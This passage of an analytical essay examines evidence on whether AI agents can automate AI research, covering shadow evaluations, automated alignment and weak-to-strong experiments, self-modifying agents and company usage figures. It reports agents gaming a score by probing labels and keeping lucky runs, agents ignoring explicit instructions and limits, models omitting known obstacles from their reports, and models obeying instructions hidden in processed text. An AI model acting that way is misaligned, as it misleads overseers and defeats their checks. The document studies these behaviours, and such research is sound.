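Agents can also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the accepted ones. If reviewers accept a poor paper one time in ten, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9^10). Sakana's result is more informative than an acceptance alone because Sakana disclosed how many papers it had submitted.

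### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton University, AISI and elsewhere designed an alternative that they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper without showing it the paper. The people who wrote the paper then grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

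They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. They chose Claude Opus 4.8 because it did best in trial runs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran it in OpenClaw, a harness that works with any company's models. For each question, the agent had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top AI conference. It had $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, further credit for running experiments on GPUs, its own virtual machine and full web access.

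| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN | What the reviewers criticised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that did not follow |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Dense writing that hid what mattered |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Limited interest, with little justification against earlier work |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Some new datasets and methods, but mostly built on earlier work |
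| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Clear rejection of both |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | |

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also understood the questions and proposed research directions that closely resembled those of the human authors. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the expert reviewers found the proposals impressive.

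The agents then rejected these promising directions on bad evidence. They tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, saw no effect, and presented that as a substantial finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards, even when it was going badly.

This is a problem for the idea that agents can make up for poor judgment by running many small experiments. Suppose 20 of an agent's ideas would work. If each experiment detects a working idea 80% of the time, the agent keeps 16 of them. If the experiments are so small that they detect a working idea only 20% of the time, it keeps 4 and has results that seem to show the other 16 are useless. Running more small experiments doesn't recover those 16 unless the agent also suspects that its tests were too small.

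The agents spent less than half of their $3,000, although they could see their spending and their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. They rushed through the initial exploration in a few hours, and stopped with hours left and papers that didn't meet their own standard. In early results on RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents also made rapid progress at first and then got little out of the remaining time, though the agents here had days to work.

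The agents responded poorly to criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get AI reviews of their drafts, from a second agent and from outside tools. Across dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had.

They also ignored plain instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be, so both papers would have failed the conference's formal requirements as well.

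Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its coding agents, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. They gave the model the same time and money, and nearly all the same failures appeared. In July, OpenAI had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. So a model that was useful to a company for a well-defined research job still couldn't answer an open-ended question.

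### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers is a very small sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would have a one in four chance of failing both times. The low scores partly make up for the small sample, since an agent that usually came close would probably have scored better than 1 and 2 out of 6. The results are good evidence that these agents couldn't do such work reliably, but weaker evidence about how often they might succeed across many questions.

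The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question themselves, so they might have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were on the team, also had a stake in the result because they are known for arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as other technologies have. They acknowledge in their essay that this could influence the research. They looked for collaborators with other views, and have released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can judge it. Bias could have lowered the papers' scores by a point or so, but it can't explain hand-picked data or a paper over the length limit.

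Another limit of this study is that no human researcher worked under the same deadline. RE-Bench gave people and agents the same hours, but the human authors in this study had taken months over their papers, and a good researcher might not write a NeurIPS paper in six days either. The deadline wasn't what stopped the agents, since they left time and money unused, but giving a human researcher the same six days would have helped show how much of the failure was specific to AI.

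The results will also age quickly. OpenAI had rated none of its GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, as High for self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger than Sol. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with more papers, better harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If the newer models still retreat to weak ideas within hours, progress in engineering has not improved their judgment. If they don't, ordinary progress may have closed the gap before automated research could.

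### Model or harness

A commenter on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that many of the failures came from the harness rather than the model. The surrounding software could keep track of the goal, budget time, and decide when to stop exploring and when the work is good enough.

An engineer could, in an afternoon, write a rule that stops an agent from submitting while half its money is unspent, or a check on the length of the paper. A competent research agent could probably write them too. If most of the failures are this easy to fix, automated research engineering could repair part of what looks like missing research ability within weeks.

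The Codex run counts against this, because two quite different harnesses led to nearly the same failures. But Codex is a programming tool, so a harness designed to manage long research projects might still do better.

Some of the failures look hard to fix by changing the harness. A harness can force an agent to use the rest of its budget, but it can't determine what would be worth using it on. The agents already had instructions to ask for reviews, and the reviews raised many of the right objections, yet the agents didn't change course. Some members of the team think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they had locked themselves into a view of the problem and couldn't make use of the feedback. If the second group is right, a simple fix is more likely to work, such as giving the reviews to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't already reached its own conclusions.

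### Separating the parts of research judgment

Tests of research judgment on its own are rarer than tests of engineering. In some, AI systems predict which of two ideas will do better, and in others they judge whether a proposal is sound. Each of these tests covers a single decision. The shadow evaluations don't isolate judgment, because the agents also had to write code and manage their time, but they reveal more about where judgment fails.

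| Part of judgment | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| Proposing directions | Well: close to the human authors' own ideas |
| Deciding what evidence would settle the question | Badly: small or invented datasets |
| Finding faults in a finished draft | Fairly well: AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections |
| Changing course after finding a fault | Badly: caveats in place of new experiments |
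| Deciding when the work is finished | Badly: stopped early, below their own standard |

The agents' ideas were fine in these two cases, although critics often describe having good ideas as the missing skill. The agents failed at the steps between having an idea and knowing whether it works. Two cases are limited evidence, but one wouldn't expect this pattern if research taste were a single skill. The steps where the agents failed are closer to error recovery, and it seems easier to train an agent for them. For example, a developer could score an agent on whether it detects a known effect with an experiment it designed. However, the questions came from the human authors, so the agents only had to propose ways to answer them. They didn't have to decide whether the questions were worth asking, which is probably the hardest part to test.

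### Consequences for premise 1 and the circularity objection

On the weaker reading, premise 1 now has good support. Agents did all the engineering for two research projects on their own, they have beaten experts on several scored tasks, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at about the level of a good engineering assistant. The main caution is that most of these tests use small models and short training runs. OpenAI's agents also still usually fail at writing the code that serves models to users.

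The stronger reading, that agents need little or no supervision, has less support. Forgetting instructions and misjudging a budget are failures of coherence, and the Build and Run phases require coherence as much as the Decide phase does. An agent that ignores explicit limits would need supervision during an expensive training run, just as an engineer would.

The difference between agents' results on scored and open-ended tasks shows that their engineering can improve without the rest of their research ability. The rest of research still requires something agents lack, so the objection that they would need the missing skills to do the research that closes the gaps still applies there.

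It is still disputed how much AI progress needs open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to bring quick gains in efficiency and other things that a program can measure, and they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. However, they concede that it isn't yet known whether progress depends on open-ended research. Recursive describes its three scored tasks as covering better training algorithms, faster training and more efficient use of hardware, which together account for a good part of AI progress. A company could work intensively on these with agents that have no research judgment. It would get cheaper and somewhat stronger models, but it would close only the skill gaps that shrink when models get generally better.

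For gaps that need a new idea, a company could still hand whole projects to agents and have researchers judge the results. The shadow evaluations directly tested this arrangement. The time a researcher spends per successful project is the time needed to review one attempt, divided by the success rate. Suppose a project would take a researcher 500 hours and a careful review takes 25. If agents succeed one time in ten, each success takes 250 hours of reviewing, so the researcher gets twice as much done. At one in four, each success takes 100 hours, and the researcher gets five times as much done.

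So agents wouldn't need to be reliable to speed up research, if there are enough good questions to give them and enough chips to run the attempts. But the speedup depends heavily on how long each review takes. If a review takes 100 hours, a researcher whose agent succeeds on one in four attempts gets only 1.25 times as much done as they would alone, and one whose agent succeeds on one in ten would do better to work alone. Reviews take longer when agents leave out the obstacles they met, which the GPT-6.2 models do more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

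## Experiments in which AI systems repaired a weakness in AI systems

The most direct evidence on premise 3, that more AI research can repair the remaining skill gaps, comes from experiments in which people asked AI systems to fix a known fault in a model or an agent. Several of these experiments succeeded in 2025 and 2026, but the gains did not always extend beyond the score the system was trying to raise. That matters because a gap such as poor judgment affects far more situations than any one score covers.

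### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

The broadest of these experiments is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic and its collaborators. The researchers used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. These included giving in to a user's false belief, stating something the model knows to be false, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions hidden in text the model processes. Some of these would matter to a self-sustaining agent. For example, a thief could steal from an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a supplier's email.

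The researchers chose the ten failures because they are widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. For each, they picked a small target model and three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored one half. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

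Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and code on a forum. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

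The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The gains also carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw, to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and, in almost every comparison, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the failures, which were run with an auditing tool called Petri. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so the transfer seems to depend heavily on people having measured each failure in several ways.

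The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, but two runs of the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. An agent that still had most of its original weakness would not count as repaired under premise 3.

Anthropic contrasts the 85% on deception with 20% for human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner are more cautious and don't call this a direct comparison. They collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Keeping the best of many also inflates the score. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about 3 points in their scores, the top one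 would look about 8 points better than it was. That inflation is too small to explain the gap, but the agents' chance to learn from failed attempts might explain much of it.

The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Another 30 runs, each starting from one of the human ideas, did no better than 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction, so agents apparently needed little human judgment to choose a method here. One reason may be that the research literature already contained good methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published approach, and in a single run, removing the literature survey cut the gain from 29% to 21%. A skill gap that nobody has yet learned to reduce would be a harder test.

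Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran an experiment closer to the work AI companies do. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training. Over about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. This is good evidence that agents can do part of a company's post-training with little help, at least for these ten failures. The researchers didn't test whether the gains would survive later training on other tasks.

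### Strong models with weak teachers

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a less familiar problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are, and researchers study this by using a weak model in place of the person. The weak model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and the aim is to train a strong model on this data so that it does as well as if the labels had been correct.

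Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an experiment in training a student model with a weak teacher. The score runs from 0, no better than the teacher, to 1, as good as a student trained on correct labels. On a task about which chat replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean about 65% and a score of 0.97 about 79%.

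The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works on new data, because the agents could submit unlimited answers and see the score each time. Some kept the luckiest training run and built the next one on it. Some worked out correct labels by changing their answer to a single question and checking whether the score rose. On maths problems, agents found that the most common answer was often right, and on coding problems they ran the code. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Some of the tricks also worked on harder test questions from other sources, so a standard test of generalisation would have missed them.

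Wen and colleagues then checked how far the agents' methods transferred.

- They moved two methods from chat replies to maths and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. One worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.
- They tried another of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

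The researchers suspect that the production attempt failed because they didn't get a good enough signal out of the base model, and they had tried only one simple way to get it. A few more weeks of engineering might have fixed it. But the claim under examination is about weaknesses in the models companies actually use, and a method that needs more research at each new scale closes a gap more slowly than its first result suggests. The failure also fits Erdil's view that small experiments are a poor guide to what works with a lot of computing power.

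The two experiments had different results on whether human direction helps. Nine agents that started from different, loosely described directions did much better at weak-to-strong training than nine that chose their own, because the second group soon crowded into a few approaches. In the August study, assigning different human ideas to five agents didn't help. Wen and colleagues suspect that agents may need diversity more than taste. If so, a company could get some of the benefit of human direction by telling its agents to try different things, which takes little judgment.

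### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Anthropic experiments used agents to improve a separate model, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own software. The name refers to an older theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change helped. The new system tests its changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

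The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every working version of a coding agent. In each round, it picks a version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests and stores the new version. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

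The underlying language model stayed the same. The gains came from changes such as better editing tools, better handling of long texts, and a step in which the agent reviewed its own work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that these features also improved results with other models and on other benchmarks. But they had deliberately started with an agent that had only two tools, so some of the gains probably came from features that engineers were already giving to other agents.

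The design relies on self-improvement being a coding task, so that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, tested self-improvement on tasks other than coding. Its agents have one part that does the task and another that modifies the agent, and the agent can rewrite both. This self-modification raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267, roughly matching the original system.

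They also ran both systems on two tasks outside coding. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making the robot walk, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
| --- | --- | --- |
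| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, after people adapted it to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for the original system show that its improvement loop didn't transfer by itself. The system chose what to change by following fixed instructions that people had written for coding agents, and these were almost useless elsewhere. After people rewrote the instructions, the system did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the remaining difference could be chance. This is a small example of the problem with premise 3, since a loop that makes agents better engineers doesn't necessarily make them better at anything else.

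However, the starting agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, which makes the contrast look larger than it was. If accepted and rejected papers were about equally common, an agent that fixed the format and then guessed would score about 0.5. On that assumption, the hyperagents' real gain was from about 0.5 to 0.710, a little above the existing reviewer's score.

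Some of the improvement transferred to a new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the modifying part of agents that had worked on paper review and robots, froze it, and used it to build agents that grade solutions to olympiad maths problems. After 50 rounds, the best agents scored 0.630, whereas those built by the original modifying part scored 0.0. In its earlier work, the modifying part had added a log of scores across versions and a memory file for its conclusions. For example, it had recorded that one earlier version rejected too many papers and that another was better balanced. These additions modestly repaired the weakness in learning on the job, which nobody had set as a target.

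But the transferred part mostly saved time. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves, agents with the head start reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. People supplied the tasks and the scoring throughout, and the agents couldn't change either.

### A model that edits its own weights

When an agent improves its harness, its underlying model stays the same. In the November 2026 preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues tried to get a model to change itself without any of the usual training. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a coding environment that blocked training. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times to test edits.

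Its main weakness was that many answers never ended. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Each session began with a report of how often this happened, and the model had to find a cause and a fix.

In eight sessions with a final check on reserved problems, the AI system submitted three edits. In the other five sessions, it withdrew its edit or made none. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another added 4.0 points, and the third added 0.5, which could be chance. Two earlier sessions had produced nothing, so two of ten sessions gave a clear improvement. The best edit was a small, uniform change to one setting in 48 layers. It cut the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point fall is close to the 6.6-point gain in accuracy, so the edited model probably improved mainly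 by finishing more answers, with little change in its maths ability.

Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights, so it doesn't show an improved model improving itself further. They describe the model in use as only getting better over the sessions, which is true in the sense that they replaced the old edit whenever they found a better one.

They also tested a much more severe fault, overwriting eight rows of one of the model's matrices with noise. The damaged copy then solved no maths problems. The undamaged model, which had been told only that some values were corrupt, found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in that matrix and capped the extreme values. This raised the copy's score on new maths problems to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. On six image benchmarks that were not used in the repair, the copy's score rose from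 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

That is the best transfer in any of these experiments, but the researchers had planted the fault, so it had a single cause. By contrast, nobody knows of a single place in a model that causes poor judgment. Model size also mattered, as the versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion weights broke themselves when they tried the same things, and the one with 2 billion made no edit.

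*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra stopped that model from repeating itself endlessly, but it couldn't improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that rarely repeats itself. If the report is right, this kind of editing works when a specific fault is holding a model back and does little when the model isn't very able. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November.

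### Why these weaknesses were repairable

In all of these experiments, people chose the weakness, and a program could score an attempt within hours. This is consistent with the survey by Chen and colleagues, who rank the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves, from formal proof checkers (strongest) to a model's opinion of its own work (weakest). They find that the strongest improvements come with the strongest signals.

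In most of these cases, the model already had all or most of the ability, and the repair got the model to use it.

| Experiment | Sign that the ability was already there | Time to test an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten kinds of bad behaviour | 74% of the methods trained the model on its own outputs | About 30 minutes of training, plus scoring |
| Weak-to-strong training | The score measures how much of the strong model's own potential the method recovers | Less than two hours for each training run |
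| Self-rewriting agents | The underlying model never changed | A first check on 3 to 10 tasks |
| Weight editing | 96% of the answers it finished were correct in one session's starting report | Up to 20 test runs in a session of about three hours |

A model that gives in to users can usually also disagree with them, so training only has to make the better behaviour more common. It is much less clear that current models already have the skills to run a shop or direct research well. In some of the failures described earlier, the model does seem to have the ability it needs. For example, GPT-6.2's habit of leaving out obstacles it knows about is close to the failures that the August study reduced, since the model only has to mention the obstacles. Automated researchers could plausibly repair that quite soon. An agent that can't tell which dataset would settle a question may lack the ability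 altogether, and these experiments are weak evidence that automated researchers could supply it.

### Skills with slow or disputed scores

Long-horizon coherence can be scored fairly clearly, because one can see whether an agent finished a long project, but measuring it takes a long time. Suppose a company wants to improve its agents at week-long projects, and a good method would raise their success rate from 50% to 60%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 385 week-long runs for each method. At the $4 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid to run their agents, the runs would cost about $260,000 per method, or $39 million for 150 methods.

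A large AI company could afford that, but the time required is a bigger problem. If five agents each test one method at a time and learn from each result, 150 methods take 30 rounds. At a week per round, that is seven months, compared with two days in the August study. The company could test more methods at once, but then the agents would have fewer earlier results to learn from when choosing each method. So agents might still be able to repair coherence this way with a slow score, but the work would take much of a year instead of days, even if they wrote all the code instantly.

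Chen, Wen and Kirchner raise the same concern about their own field. They expect the harder failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, and they worry that progress on these will be slower than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

People disagree about the right answers to questions of research judgment. The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* avoids this problem by scoring agents against recorded human decisions, but an agent trained on it learns to predict reviewers, who are inconsistent. A second NeurIPS committee would agree with the first on only about three in four papers. Training on such a score could bring agents up to the level of an ordinary reviewer, but it offers no obvious way to go beyond that. Deciding whether to accept a finished paper is also easier than deciding which project to start.

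Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that safety research includes vague tasks in which neither people nor agents notice the errors, so a research programme could confidently conclude that it had succeeded when it hadn't. The same could happen to a company that used a flawed measure to train its agents' judgment. Their scores would rise, and the company might discover the problem only when the agents' projects kept failing.

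AI systems could build the training tasks themselves. Chen and colleagues survey self-play methods, in which a model sets problems for itself and learns from solving them. These methods still need a reliable signal that an answer is good. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest letting their agents generate new tasks as they improve, which their experiments didn't allow.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose two tools for harder cases but tried neither. The simpler one would turn a few transcripts of a newly found failure into a realistic test for it. This could help with coherence, since companies must have many records of agents losing track of long projects. The other would predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, and would look for short, cheap measures that predict long, expensive outcomes. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already suggested training agents to predict experimental results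 to develop research taste. But someone would first have to run enough long projects to learn which short measures predict their outcomes, so repairing coherence would begin with a slow stage that faster engineering does little to shorten.

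## What AI companies report from their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on the agents their own researchers use. These figures cover ordinary work over many months, including jobs that no program can score, so they show things that short experiments miss. But each company collected nearly all of its figures itself, and often had its own AI models judge the results.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

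In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" within a year, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met this goal, which it had chosen and defined itself, and it also measured its own progress. It added that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the six months before the announcement, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

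In the November follow-up, OpenAI estimates that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

If mistakes accumulated steadily over time, an agent that finishes 46% of three-hour tasks would finish about 21% of six-hour tasks (0.46 × 0.46). OpenAI's agents did much better than that on the longer tasks. Researchers may choose long tasks more carefully, or the kind of work may matter more than its length. The rates for particular kinds of work make the second explanation plausible. Most of the rates in the table come from OpenAI, and those for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

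| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Agents still succeed at building richer practice environments only 29% of the time. This figure matters most for the claim that automated research would close the skill gaps, because Erdil and his colleagues at Mechanize see such environments as the way to give agents more general skills.

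OpenAI also estimated success rates for broader categories between August and October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. So agents did worse at this part of research engineering than at some of the work around it. The analysis figure doesn't show that agents have good research judgment, since analysis can range from summarising a log to deciding whether a result is real. Researchers also told OpenAI that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting.

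The tasks that agents complete reliably are much shorter. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. Google's data give about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggested task lengths 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

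### Which tasks researchers hand over

OpenAI warns that its success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed what they asked agents to do. Even if agents never improved, and always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving serving code, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% as monitoring grew from a fifth of the requests to half.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, the company found that agents were doing notably more technical help and monitoring of runs, which have the highest success rates in the table. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would lower the success rate. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

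The data also leave out work that researchers never delegate to agents. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced in August. If researchers think agents choose research directions badly, they won't give agents that task, and the success rates will hardly reflect this weakness.

In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Vague tasks are probably the hardest to classify, so leaving out unclear outcomes may have made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI changed its method for November, so the two reports are not strictly comparable.

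OpenAI could largely remove the selection effect by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March. This would not cover work that nobody delegates, but it would show how much the agents themselves had improved.

### How much the agents are worth to researchers

In October, OpenAI's researchers used agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much agents are used, so they include time spent on useless experiments.

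OpenAI also asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a rough estimate of uplift from these answers. Under the formula, a team that lost 40% of its labor would work at 77% of its old speed (0.6 to the power of 0.5), so agents that exactly make up for that loss make research about 1.3 times as fast. The same calculation for computing power gives 1.2. The survey questions were hypothetical and the formula is simple, but an uplift of 1.2 to 1.3 is far below what some employees report for their own work.

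Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer working with a 2024 model. This comparison closely resembles OpenAI's definition of a High rating for self-improvement, the rating GPT-6.2 Astra received. The poll supports the weaker reading of premise 1, but it is little evidence of how much faster the whole company works.

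### Who had the ideas

For the November report, OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the core ideas behind its recent models. The pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, though models had helped implement those ideas.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said some ideas came out of conversations with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

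This is the most direct evidence so far on whether agents contribute research judgment inside a company. It comes from a few people's recollections, and they may have forgotten small suggestions from agents that led to their ideas. If they remember correctly, people supplied nearly all the ideas and agents did much of the implementation, the same division of labor that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for the superhuman coder.

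Researchers also told OpenAI that agents lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that needed close review before anyone scaled it up. One pre-training researcher believed they still picked better ideas than agents did, but had no confidence that this would last long.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Human code review then became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

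Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff shipped. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that research may have sped up far less. A comment on his post gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each project needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work. Even if coding became instant, staff could finish only twice as many projects and would ship only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the extra code is code that nobody would have bothered to write before. It may be useful, but on average it is worth less than the code people used to write by hand.

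In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which it defines as doing the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made these ratings. If the 26% referred to researchers' hours and those hours fell to zero, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Help with the other 74% would increase this speedup, while time spent supervising would reduce it.

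Anthropic also tested research judgment by comparing the next step a researcher chose during a research session with the one a model proposed. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary on gentic.news. If the comparison was fair, Claude went from about as good as the researchers at these decisions to clearly better. But the model was choosing a step in a project that somebody had already decided to do. The shadow evaluations suggest that agents struggle later, when they have to decide what evidence would settle a question or respond to bad news.

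Anthropic's staff have given much larger estimates of uplift in polls. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. By October, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal polls, and because individual gains are not the same as the company's gain. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

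Even if 55% of the work really were done 12 times as fast, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to about twofold.

### Whether the models improve faster

The speed at which models improve is the useful measure for judging whether automated research closes skill gaps. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its *Epoch Capabilities Index* has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or 1.17 times Epoch AI's rate. The difference may not mean much, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

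This is a weak test of the claim because heavy use of agents is recent. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, so the company must have done most of the research behind it before June. Any large effect on the index would probably show up only in later models.

The index can also rise faster without help from agents. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at a time when coding agents could do little AI research. An acceleration that follows the spread of agents could also have another cause.

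OpenAI has also published data on how well its models predict text they have not seen, a measure of progress in pre-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this measure changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The improvement coincided with heavier use of agents, but it began several models before GPT-6.2, the first model for which the pre-training researchers credited Codex with any of the core ideas. Better implementation or more computing power would therefore explain its start better than agents' ideas. Toby Ord, a researcher who has written about AI and computing power, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

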